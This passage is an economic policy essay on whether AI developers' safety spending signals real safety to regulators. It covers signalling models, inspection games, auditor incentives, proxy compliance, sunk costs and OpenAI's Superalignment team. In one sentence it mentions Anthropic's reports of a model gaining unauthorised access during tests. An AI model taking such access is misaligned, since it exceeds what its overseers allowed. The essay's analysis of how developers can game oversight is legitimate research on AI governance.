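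A strong applicant could still stand out by submitting something much better, but this may not be worth the effort. Suppose that 80% of applicants are strong and that everyone submits the same application. The employer gives them all an average rating, four fifths of the way from weak to strong, so a strong applicant would gain only the remaining fifth by standing out. Both groups will keep submitting the same application if strong applicants find that gain too small to justify the extra work, and if weak applicants find the average rating worth the effort of applying. AI developers could end up in the same position if regulators already presume that most of them are safe, because a safe developer would then gain little by distinguishing itself.

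*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) studies workers early in their careers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In the separating equilibrium, employers still learn how able each worker is. But because weaker workers buy output, the strongest workers have to submit more to stay ahead, and they work harder than they did before AI unless AI output is very cheap. The paper cites research on cover letters by Cui and colleagues as evidence that AI can also make signals less informative. After an AI writing tool arrived, the link between a letter's quality and an employer's response weakened by half, and employers relied more on work histories.

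These models are about job seekers, and AI does not make it cheaper for a developer to pay real salaries. But outsiders often judge developers by their papers, test reports and safety frameworks. AI can help write all of these, and a developer can use its own AI without paying the market price.

Suppose AI lets the unsafe developer produce the visible results of a programme that costs 110 for 55. If the safe developer still works in the old way, separation fails for the same reason as with the rich developer. If AI also halves the safe developer's costs, a programme with twice as much output will separate them as well as the old one did. Separation therefore depends on which developer saves more. Vaccari's assumption that weaker senders save more seems plausible here, because an unsafe developer that only needs its reports to look convincing can skip the checking that a safe developer would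 insist on.

In Vaccari's model, strong applicants can also offer evidence, such as a supervised work trial, that is harder to replace with AI. They rely on it as much as they can, because this is where their advantage over weaker applicants in producing evidence is greatest. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a test that outsiders design and watch.

### The case for sincerity

A company that has hired hundreds of safety researchers may deserve less suspicion. If it only wanted to look responsible, it could publish a set of principles for almost nothing and assign talented researchers to its products instead of paying them to look for problems that might delay a release. If it also supports rules that its competitors oppose and holds back profitable models, a sceptic has to find a separate commercial motive for each decision, and concern about safety starts to look like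 the simpler explanation.

Hiring safety researchers may also be riskier for an unsafe developer than for a safe one. Many people choose this work because they are worried about AI. If managers at an unsafe developer ignore them, they may resign and explain why in public, or report what they have seen to a regulator.

In the numerical example, suppose the unsafe developer expects resignations and leaks to cost it 45. A programme of 60 now costs it 105 in total, more than the 100 it would gain, so it no longer copies the safe developer. The safe developer still pays a net 20 for something worth 40. The programme now separates the two, as would any programme costing between 55 and 120.

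This argument depends on the researchers seeing the results that matter and being free to report them. A developer can reduce its expected loss by keeping them away from release decisions or by having them sign strict confidentiality agreements. A regulator should therefore check both conditions before treating the size of a safety team as evidence. A team of 30 that meets them could be better evidence than a team of 300 that does not.

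Safety spending is also stronger evidence if it dates from before regulators offered anything in return. Spence noted that some characteristics people could change work like indices in practice, because changing them isn't worth it. Owning a house makes someone look like a better borrower, for example, but nobody buys a house just to get better loan terms. Similarly, a developer that spent on safety when regulators offered nothing for it could not have been seeking leniency, though it may have wanted to attract staff, investors or customers. Once developers expect leniency, regulators may have to change how they respond to such spending.

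Even sincere spending can be hard to interpret, because executives who doubt the risks may fund safety work to placate employees who take them seriously. The spending would then be evidence about those employees, who may have little influence over whether the company releases a model.

### Why low spending can be more informative

In the example with two developers, spending separates safe from unsafe either completely or not at all. Real developers vary in wealth, motives and costs, so some unsafe ones will copy a safety programme and others will decide it isn't worth the money. Spence likewise expected that random differences in cost would prevent employers from distinguishing perfectly between applicants. A regulator can still learn something from a developer's spending, but low spending is often more informative than high spending.

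Suppose there are 100 safe developers and 100 unsafe ones, and 95 of the safe developers and 50 of the unsafe ones spend heavily on safety. Before seeing a developer's spending, a regulator with no other information should give it a 50% chance of being safe. Of the 145 heavy spenders, 95 are safe, so heavy spending raises the probability to about 66%. Of the 55 light spenders, only 5 are safe, so light spending lowers it to about 9%.

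Heavy spending is weak evidence here that a developer is safe, because many unsafe developers also spend heavily. Safe developers are only 1.9 times as likely as unsafe ones to do so. Light spending is much stronger evidence that a developer is unsafe, because unsafe developers are ten times as likely as safe ones to spend lightly.

Vaccari describes a pattern like this as partial pooling. All the strong applicants and some of the weak ones send the same signal, while the remaining weak applicants reveal that they are weak by not sending it. If there are equal numbers of each type and half of the weak applicants send the signal, seeing it raises the probability that an applicant is strong from one half to two thirds, and not seeing it lowers the probability to zero.

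The result changes with the number of mimics. The table keeps the share of safe developers that spend heavily at 95%.

| Unsafe developers that spend heavily | Probability of safety after heavy spending | Probability of safety after light spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

When nine in ten unsafe developers spend heavily, heavy spending provides almost no evidence that a developer is safe. Light spending still considerably lowers the probability that one is safe, but only 15 of the 200 developers spend lightly, so the regulator will rarely see it.

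These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The calculation also depends on how much spending the regulator counts as heavy. Under a stricter standard, perhaps only 60% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones would count as heavy spenders. Heavy spending would then raise the probability of safety to 75%, but light spending would lower it only to 33%, because many safe developers would also count as light spenders. A regulator that wants to use light spending as a warning sign should therefore set a standard that nearly every safe developer can afford.

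A regulator should also consider innocent explanations for low spending. A small company with one narrow product may need little safety work, and a company that builds on someone else's model may rely on safety work the provider has already done. In Tsoy's model, firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but total safety investment behind their products does not fall. A travel agency could therefore spend nothing on safety training and still have a chatbot as safe as its competitors'.

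Regulators also have to distinguish developers that spend little on safety from those that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute could not do this with xAI. A regulator can if it has the power to make a developer open its accounts.

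## What happens when regulators change their response to the spending?

So far the regulator's offer has been fixed, and any developer that paid for the programme received leniency. In practice a regulator can watch who is paying and adjust how lenient it is. If it goes easier on developers that spend, unsafe developers have a reason to spend too, and the spending becomes weaker evidence of safety. A sensible regulator then offers less leniency. In the example below, this process settles where spending reduces the number of inspections but cannot replace them.

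### How leniency attracts mimics

Suppose the programme again costs $60 million, or a net $20 million for a safe developer, and escaping inspection is worth $40 million to a safe developer and $100 million to an unsafe one. Suppose also that 30 out of 100 developers are unsafe and that an inspection always reveals which kind a developer is. Each inspection uses one unit of the regulator's resources, and finding an unsafe developer is worth ten units. An inspection is therefore worthwhile when the chance of finding an unsafe developer exceeds 10%.

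If no developer runs the programme, the chance that a developer is unsafe is 30%, and the regulator inspects everyone. If the regulator instead exempts every developer that spends, all 70 safe developers run the programme. So do all 30 unsafe ones, because the exemption is worth 100 to each of them and the programme costs 60. The chance that a spender is unsafe is still 30%, so the regulator would do better to inspect all the spenders. But then unsafe developers would gain nothing by spending.

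A stable outcome lies between these extremes. All the safe developers spend, and so do some of the unsafe ones. The regulator will inspect some spenders and leave others alone only if it expects to do equally well either way, which means that exactly 10% of spenders must be unsafe. If *m* is the number of mimics, then

*m*/(70 + *m*) = 0.1,

which gives about 8 mimics out of the 30 unsafe developers. The other 22 do not spend. The regulator inspects all of them, because in this outcome only unsafe developers decline to spend.

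Unsafe developers must also do equally well whether they spend or not, or they would all make the same choice. If the regulator inspects a share *q* of spenders, an unsafe developer that spends pays 60 for a 1 − *q* chance of escaping inspection, which is worth 100 to it. The cost equals the expected benefit when *q* is 40%. A safe developer still gains from spending, because the programme costs it 20 and a 60% chance of escaping inspection is worth 24 to it.

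In this outcome, seeing a developer spend lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 30% to 10%. Spending can't lower the chance any further, because if fewer than 10% of spenders were unsafe, the regulator would stop inspecting them and more unsafe developers would start to spend.

The regulator now inspects about 53 developers instead of 100, but it gains nothing overall. It saves about 47 units on inspections and loses about the same amount by missing nearly five mimics. The benefits go to the safe developers, who gain 4 units each, and to anyone the programme itself protects from harm.

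A more expensive programme would allow fewer inspections.

| Cost of the programme | Share of spenders inspected | Safe developer's gain from taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 2 |
| 60 | 40% | 4 |
| 90 | 10% | 6 |

About 8 unsafe developers copy the spending in every row, because that number depends on when the regulator finds an inspection worthwhile. If inspections became cheap enough to be worthwhile whenever the chance of finding an unsafe developer exceeded 5%, only about 4 unsafe developers would spend. Making inspections cheaper would therefore strengthen spending as evidence more than asking developers to spend more would, unless the programme cost over 100 and unsafe developers stopped copying it.

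In another stable outcome of the same example, the regulator ignores spending and inspects every developer. Developers expect this, so none runs the programme to gain leniency.

### Committing to a response in advance

The regulator would do better if it could announce an inspection rate and keep to it. Suppose it promises to inspect 41% of the developers that spend and all of those that don't. No unsafe developer would then spend, because spending would cost it 60 and the lower chance of inspection would be worth only 59. Safe developers would still spend, since the lower chance of inspection is worth 23.6 to them and costs 20. The regulator would find all 30 unsafe developers and inspect about 29 of the 70 safe ones, for a total of about 59 inspections. This would leave it roughly 41 units better off than before.

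This promise is hard to keep. The 29 inspections of spenders never find anything, because the threat of inspection has already deterred the mimics. After a few years of clean results, an official who needs to save money will notice that these inspections look useless. If developers expect the regulator to drop them, unsafe developers will start spending again, and the regulator will be in the same position as if it had never made the promise.

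A law could make the promise more believable by setting a minimum inspection rate. It could also require someone outside the agency to choose developers for inspection by lottery, and it could set aside money that the agency can spend only on inspections. Developers in the United States had little reason to rely on such a promise in mid-2026, when the rules for releasing advanced models were still changing within months.

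Committing to an inspection rate is a disadvantage if the regulator has misjudged the developers. Suppose escaping inspection is actually worth 120 to an unsafe developer. At an inspection rate of 41%, spending 60 gives it a 59% chance of escaping, which is worth about 71, so all 30 unsafe developers mimic the safe ones. A regulator that kept to its rule would miss about 18 of them, while one that was free to change the rate could notice that its inspections were finding unsafe developers and inspect more. The regulator could allow for error by promising a higher rate, but above 50% the safe developers would stop spending too.

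A regulator should probably commit to a minimum inspection rate and remain free to exceed it. This protects the inspections that are easiest to cut, but it leaves developers less certain about how much leniency they will get for their spending.

### What an exemption does to a developer's standards

The example assumes each developer's type is fixed, but real developers may also change their behaviour depending on how the regulator treats them. Economists call this *hidden action*, because the regulator can't see what the developer does after receiving leniency.

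Some developers may keep their standards up partly because an inspector might visit. They look like safe developers until the regulator exempts them. Suppose such a developer could save $20 million a year by cutting the team that monitors its models, but would pay a penalty of $80 million if an inspector found out. It keeps the team as long as the chance of an inspection is above 25%. If a large safety budget earns it a full exemption, it can cut the team without risking the penalty. The money it spent to get the exemption is a sunk cost, so it gives the developer no reason to keep the team.

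The regulator would still have this reason to inspect even if spending separated the two original types perfectly. With a programme of 110, the regulator would need no inspections to deter mimics, but it would still need to inspect more than a quarter of spenders to keep this third kind of developer from lowering its standards.

Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version. One player decides whether to commit a violation, and the other decides whether to inspect. A violation brings the first player a gain *g*, and a larger penalty *p* if the inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector *k* and earns a larger reward *r* if it uncovers a violation.

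Neither player can settle on one action. If the inspector always inspects, nobody commits violations, and the inspections are wasted. If the inspector never inspects, everyone commits violations, and inspecting becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium each player acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with no better option:

- The violation rate is *k*/*r*, because at that rate the expected reward from an inspection just covers its cost.
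- The inspection rate is *g*/*p*, because at that rate the expected penalty just cancels the gain from a violation.

For the monitoring team, the gain is 20 and the penalty is 80, so the inspection rate is 25%. If an inspection costs 1 and a discovery is worth 10, the violation rate is 10%. If the penalty doubles to 160, the inspection rate falls to 12.5% and the violation rate stays at 10%. Violations would have fallen if the inspector had kept inspecting at the same rate. Rauhut (2015) explains in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that, in theory, each player's incentives affect only what the other player does.

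A regulator with a limited number of inspections faces a similar problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods in which a violation could occur. While inspections remain, the best strategy for both sides is still to act unpredictably. A regulator that exempts a developer for a fixed period gives up this unpredictability, because the developer knows exactly when it won't be inspected.

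People don't follow the theory exactly. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 participants played an inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained a participant 5 points, and the penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The higher penalty reduced both theft and inspections, with a stronger effect on theft. The theory predicted that it would reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. People stole more and inspected less than predicted when the penalty was low, and did the opposite when it was high.

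*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), which also reports on 196 participants, found that people learn only slowly in such games. AI developers and regulators employ lawyers and analysts to think about how the other side will respond, so they may behave more as the theory predicts than these participants did. Larger penalties probably deter some violations, but fewer than they would if the regulator kept inspecting at the same rate.

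Ishikawa and Fontanari question the theory on other grounds. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. High penalties did suppress crime, as did penalties only slightly above the gain from crime. Moderate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were very scarce, however, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. If crime began below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, everyone eventually became a criminal. A regulator with few inspectors could make a similar mistake if it stopped checking an industry that looks safe. But a real regulator can start inspecting again, which the simulated inspectors cannot do once they have all stopped, because they can only copy each other.

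Larger penalties can also make safety spending less useful as a signal. Suppose they raise the value of escaping inspection from 100 to 150 for an unsafe developer and change nothing for a safe one. To deter unsafe developers from copying the programme, which costs them 60, the regulator would now have to inspect 60% of spenders. The programme would then cost safe developers 20 but be worth only 16 to them, so they would give it up. Larger penalties may discourage developers from becoming unsafe, but they also give those that are already unsafe more reason to hide it.

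The same difficulty arises in training AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write programs and another to check them. In their analysis, heavier penalties for errors also weaken the incentive to check, as in the inspection game. They therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, and reduced false answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. This is only an analogy, because a regulator can't change its penalties after every inspection, but it suggests that any fixed penalties may need revision once both sides have adapted to them.

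### Paying inspectors for what they find

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying inspectors by results could leave AI companies with no effective inspectors. A government might choose this policy because, in the inspection game, a larger reward for discovering violations reduces the violation rate.

In the model, governments license private auditors to check AI companies. An auditor can invest in good tools and staff, or save the money and detect nothing. Good auditing costs an auditor one unit more than it earns from its clients. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, but each company knows which kind it has before it decides how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others behave safely only if their auditor is good.

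The paper compares two ways of paying auditors. *Bounty Incentives* pay an auditor only for catching unsafe companies. *Vigilant Incentives* pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that an auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit using the values from the paper's main example, a payment of 1.2 and a 60% chance that a good auditor detects unsafe conduct.

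| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, bad auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a good auditor deters its clients from unsafe conduct, so it never catches anyone and never gets paid. Auditors learn to stop spending money on good audits, and companies go back to unsafe conduct. The values in this example are unfavourable to bounties, since a good auditor would lose money even if every company were unsafe. But a larger bounty would not help in the last row, because the auditor would still have nobody to catch.

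Vigilant Incentives reward the good auditor for its clients' safe conduct, even though it has discovered nothing. But as the first row shows, an auditor whose clients are always safe does better if it stops looking, so auditors in the model sometimes become complacent and unsafe conduct returns. The scheme also needs the government to do some checking itself, so that it can discover what the auditors missed. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), adds that paying auditors has a weaker effect when there are about 10 AI companies instead of 50. That matters for the most advanced AI systems, which only a few companies develop.

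The inspection game and the model in *Both Eyes Open* seem to give conflicting results about rewards because they make different assumptions about timing. In the inspection game, the developer chooses without knowing whether an inspector will come, while in *Both Eyes Open*, companies adjust after seeing how good the auditor is. The assumption in *Both Eyes Open* fits a small industry in which developers know their auditors well.

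A government can unintentionally create a bounty if legislators set a regulator's budget by the number of violations it finds. The regulator that committed to inspecting 41% of spenders found no violations among them. Legislators who judged it by that number would cut its budget, even though the absence of violations was a sign that the policy worked.

### Meeting the visible requirement and no more

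Regulators can only reward what they see, and developers can concentrate their effort on what is visible. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) call it *proxy compliance* when a company meets a visible requirement but does less than it should to reduce harm.

In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to organisations that use it. The vendor decides how open its system is to outside scrutiny and, separately, how much to spend on preventing harm. Organisations will buy the system only if the vendor meets a minimum standard of openness. They can monitor the system after buying it, but they have less reason to do so if switching vendors would be expensive, because they could do little about any problem they found.

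The vendor is only as open as the minimum standard requires, because more openness would cost it money and give a regulator more evidence with which to penalise it. How much it then spends on preventing harm depends on how likely it is to get caught. The paper illustrates this with a system that has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and for which the best policy would be to eliminate the risk.

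| Conditions | Openness | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers find it hard to leave, no independent audits | Exactly the minimum | 37% |
| Customers can leave more easily, no independent audits | Exactly the minimum | 27% |
| Customers can leave more easily, strong independent audits | Exactly the minimum | 0% |

A regulator that looked only at the vendor's openness would see the same thing in all three cases.

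The model leaves out two important parts of the problem. It assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is, so there are no safe and unsafe types to tell apart, and that the regulator never relaxes its policy in response to what it sees. But we can use the same equations to work out what would happen if it did. Suppose the regulator halved the penalties for vendors that met the minimum standard. In the first case, the chance of harm would rise from 37% to about 48%, but the vendor would be as open as before, so the increased danger would not be visible.

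Burnat and Davidson present their figures as an illustration, not as an estimate of real effects. They also warn that an audit can become another visible requirement if the auditor is not independent or if nobody acts on the findings.

### When safety work becomes evidence against the developer

The vendor in this model avoids openness because a regulator could use it to impose penalties. A developer can have the same worry about its safety research. If a regulator imposed the heaviest available penalty for reports like Anthropic's of unauthorised access during tests, other developers would have a reason to run fewer tests or look less closely at the results. Being too lenient towards safety spending attracts mimics, but overly harsh penalties for what the spending reveals may discourage safe developers from doing the work.

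Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) modelled this danger in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a new product and investigating early on whether the product would cause harm. At first neither the firm nor the regulator knows how serious the harm would be, and anything the firm learns becomes public. If the firm spends more on the investigation, it is more likely to find out, but the product is less likely to succeed.

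The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. If it knows how harmful the product is, it can either ban it or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't know, it can pay for its own investigation, and it may also be able to ban the product without proof of harm. The regulator looks after consumers, who receive the fines, and ignores the firm's profits.

The authors then asked what would happen if the regulator always made the decision that was best for consumers and the firm taken together, given what it knew at the time. This sounds ideal, but under such a regulator the firm never investigates early. There are two cases:

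- If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefit, the regulator allows the product when it has no proof of harm. The firm can sell it without paying a fine, so evidence of harm can only cost it money.
- If the expected harm is larger than the total benefit, the regulator bans the product unless someone can show that it is less harmful than expected. The firm then seems to have a good reason to investigate. But the regulator itself will do enough investigating only if fines transfer the firm's whole profit to consumers. With fines that high, the firm earns nothing from the product even if the evidence saves it from a ban.

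Rules can encourage early investigation only by making the regulator's later decisions worse. Under the remedy that Figueroa and colleagues derive, the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm, but its investigation budget is limited and fines must stay below the maximum.

Suppose the firm expects to earn 20 if the harm is known, after allowing for fines and the chance of a ban. If the harm remains unknown, the regulator bans the product and the firm earns nothing. A well-funded regulator has an 80% chance of discovering the harm, so a firm that doesn't investigate can expect to earn 16, and learning the answer early would add only 4. If a smaller budget cuts the regulator's chance to 25%, the firm can expect only 5 without its own evidence, and early knowledge is worth 15. The firm will then accept a greater risk of failing to develop the product in order to investigate it. If fines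 took all the profit, early knowledge would be worth nothing in either case.

The remedy works only when the product's expected harm exceeds its benefit to consumers. If the benefit is larger, the regulator will leave an unproven product on the market, and the firm in the model won't investigate under any combination of fines, bans and budgets. The remedy also leads the regulator to ban some acceptable products that a larger investigation would have cleared.

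The model only partly fits AI developers. It covers products that are hard to change once people discover the harm, such as asbestos. An AI developer can often retrain or restrict a model, so it may want to find problems and fix them, as the safe developer in the spending example does. A developer can also keep its findings secret. Figueroa and colleagues expect that secrecy would make a regulator more cautious. That caution would give the firm more reason to investigate and publish in some cases and less in others, but they do not work out which effect would be larger.

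The regulator needs inspections to deter mimics, so a small investigation budget would be a poor choice against them. It could maintain that deterrent and still give developers a reason to look for problems by lowering penalties for problems they report and keeping full penalties for those they conceal and inspectors find. Unlike a discount for a large safety budget, this would reward developers for giving the regulator useful information. The regulator would have to check that they were not reporting trivial problems to distract it from serious ones.

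Developers would also have to believe the promise of lower penalties. Once a developer has reported a serious problem, the regulator already has the information and may come under pressure to punish the developer severely. In the model, the rules limit the fines the regulator can impose, so it can't impose a larger fine after the firm has revealed the harm. An AI regulator would need a similar legal limit, because it could most easily abandon its own promises after the reports that most alarmed the public.

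## Does money already spent bind a developer's later conduct?

A regulator that inspects a developer less often needs something else to keep the developer careful. Money the developer has already spent can't do this, because it is gone whatever the developer does next. Suppose a developer has spent $60 million on a safety programme and could earn an extra $30 million by releasing its next model untested. It is $60 million down if it tests the model and $30 million down if it doesn't. Skipping the tests is therefore worth $30 million, and would be worth the same if the developer had spent nothing on safety or ten times as much.

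Managers who approved a large safety budget might feel bound by it, since people sometimes persist with a project because they have already paid for it. But a regulator that counted on this would be relying on a mistake in the managers' reasoning, which their successors might not make.

### What survives a change of mind

Past spending can affect later conduct if it bought something that lasts. Patell and Guest describe this effect in Fearon's example of a government that mobilises troops. The government can't recover the cost, but it is now more likely to win a war, which makes fighting more attractive.

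Testing tools can work in the same way. Suppose it costs $30 million to have contractors test a model, and the tests save the developer $20 million by preventing accidents. A developer that cares only about profit will skip them. Now suppose earlier managers spent $50 million on tools that cut the cost of testing a model to $10 million. The same developer now gains $10 million from testing each model, so it will run the tests. The $50 million is still a sunk cost, but the developer tests its models because it has the tools.

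A competitor's launch could reverse this. If testing would delay a release and cost the developer another $15 million in lost sales, the developer will skip the tests again. Tools also become outdated, as routine cybersecurity tests did once leading models got nearly everything right.

The table sorts common kinds of safety spending, starting with those that would best survive if a developer's managers lost interest in safety.

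| Spending | What would remain | What managers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | The findings, which anyone can use | Ignore the findings in their own products |
| Secure buildings and hardware | Most of the protection, if someone maintains it | Relax the access rules |
| Testing tools | The software, until models outgrow it | Stop running the tests or disregard the results |
| Monitoring systems | The software | Switch it off or make it less sensitive |
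| Contracts with outside testers | The testers' work until the contract ends | Let the contract lapse |
| Safety staff | Whatever they wrote down or built | Reassign or dismiss them |
| Computing time | The results of finished experiments | Give the chips to product teams |

Durable spending isn't always the most valuable kind, since tools and secure buildings are of little use without people who know what to look for. It may also be weaker evidence of good intentions. Even an unsafe developer has business reasons to want a secure building, so having one could make a developer's later conduct safer while giving regulators little evidence of its intentions.

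### When intentions or stakes change

Patell and Guest discuss two problems that can make a signal unreliable after a state has sent it. In a *type shift*, the state's intentions change because new people take over or the existing leaders change their minds. In a *power shift*, the state becomes so powerful that it could gain far more by breaking its word than it could have when it sent the signal.

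They show how small the chance of a type shift must be for a signal to reassure a rival. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 10 units of harm, and losing its sovereignty to a state with overwhelming AI would do it 100. Even if the rival is certain that the other state has good intentions today, it will hold back only if the chance of those intentions changing for the worse is 10% or less.

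Suppose spending has perfectly separated safe developers from unsafe ones, but 4% of the safe ones become unsafe each year. About 8% will have become unsafe after two years and 11.5% after three. With the inspection threshold from the earlier example, the regulator could then justify exempting these developers from inspection for only about two years, even though the signal was perfect.

The developer that could save $20 million a year by cutting its monitoring team illustrates a power shift. With an $80 million penalty, a 25% chance of inspection was enough to make it keep the team. If cutting the team later becomes worth $60 million, the regulator will need a 75% chance of inspection. Above $80 million, even certain inspection won't be enough. The developer's past safety spending doesn't change any of these figures.

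Past spending also shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows. A $100 million facility is a serious commitment for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, but it equals only 0.2% of revenue once the company earns $50 billion a year. Patell and Guest warn that if AI causes massive economic growth, sums that are very large today could seem trivial later.

Their appendix contains a formal result about sunk costs. In the model, State A is going to obtain an overwhelming advantage from AI. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival, State B, doesn't know which. State A first decides whether to spend an amount *m* on a signal. State B then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*, or waits. If B waits, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive state gains *V* by using it, and a restrained one gains nothing.

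For the spending to separate the two types, B would have to attack if A didn't spend and wait if it did. A would then face one of these choices:

- A restrained state ends up with −*m* if it spends and −*c* if it doesn't, so it will spend up to *c*.
- An aggressive state ends up with *V* − *m* if it spends and −*c* if it doesn't, so it will spend up to *c* + *V*.

If any state would lose 100 in a war and an aggressive state would gain 50 from its advantage, a restrained state will spend up to 100 to avoid war and an aggressive one up to 150. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive state from spending it also deters the restrained one, so there is no separating equilibrium, in which spending would reveal a state's type. Patell and Guest show that this remains true if the aggressive state would also lose something by leaving its advantage unused.

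By contrast, even an aggressive state in the model will keep a promise if breaking it means losing at least *V*. B still can't tell which type of state it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way.

### From states to companies

Patell and Guest's result about sunk costs concerns states and depends on assumptions that may not hold for companies. In their model, a signal costs both types the same. In the earlier example, however, the safe developer recouped enough of its spending that some programmes could distinguish it from the other type. A regulator can also normally punish a company later.

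Type shift and power shift are easier to apply to companies. Competition can cause a power shift without any change in a developer's character, because skipping a month of tests is worth more when a rival is about to release a similar model. A developer may also weaken its promises as competition increases, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause development.

New owners can cause a type shift, because a buyer acquires a developer's testing tools and secure buildings but may not share the aims of the people who paid for them. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A regulator that had judged xAI by its earlier spending would then have needed to find out who set xAI's budget. However, both companies were Elon Musk's, so this sale probably changed less than a sale to a stranger would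 have.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, raised the question of whether investors make a developer less safe. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that this applied to xAI too. He had an interest in criticising a competitor, but his admission about xAI is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in his testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

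A stock-market listing might weaken a developer's reasons to spend on safety, because shareholders who want faster growth can press managers to cut work that delays releases. But a listed company also has to publish audited accounts, which might make it easier for a regulator to notice such cuts.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A visible investment in safety can disappear quickly, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years, partly by building an AI system that could do alignment research itself.

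OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as the company grew.

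If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have 1,500 unit-years over four years. Safety would get 80 of these (5.3%) if it received 20% of the original capacity each year, or 20 (1.3%) if it received 5% of the original capacity each year. Someone who remembered only "20% for safety" would expect 300 unit-years, which is 20% of the four-year total.

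About six unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received much less in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. It still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

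The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Altman. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, the episode resembles a type shift, because a change in who had influence mattered more than what the company had announced.

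Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team a little over ten months after announcing it and reassigned about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. More researchers left during the summer, and Fortune (2024) named eight by late August, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

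Leike criticised OpenAI under his own name, but Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Even an unused provision could discourage public resignations, which would otherwise harm an unsafe developer that hired a safety team for show.

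OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's report. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in reply to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future models safe. OpenAI also said it was better to move the researchers into its wider research division than to keep them separate. Holmes takes this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thinks critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside product teams may have more influence on products, but outsiders will find it harder to tell how much time those researchers still spend on safety.

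In a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports OpenAI's reply that it would uphold the promise over multiple years. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

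This reply partly matches the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the 20% covers all safety work, OpenAI could keep its promise largely with work it was already doing. The four years also run until July 2027, so nobody could prove in 2024 that the company had broken its promise.

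Later changes at OpenAI are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A regulator could not settle this dispute from OpenAI's past spending on the team.

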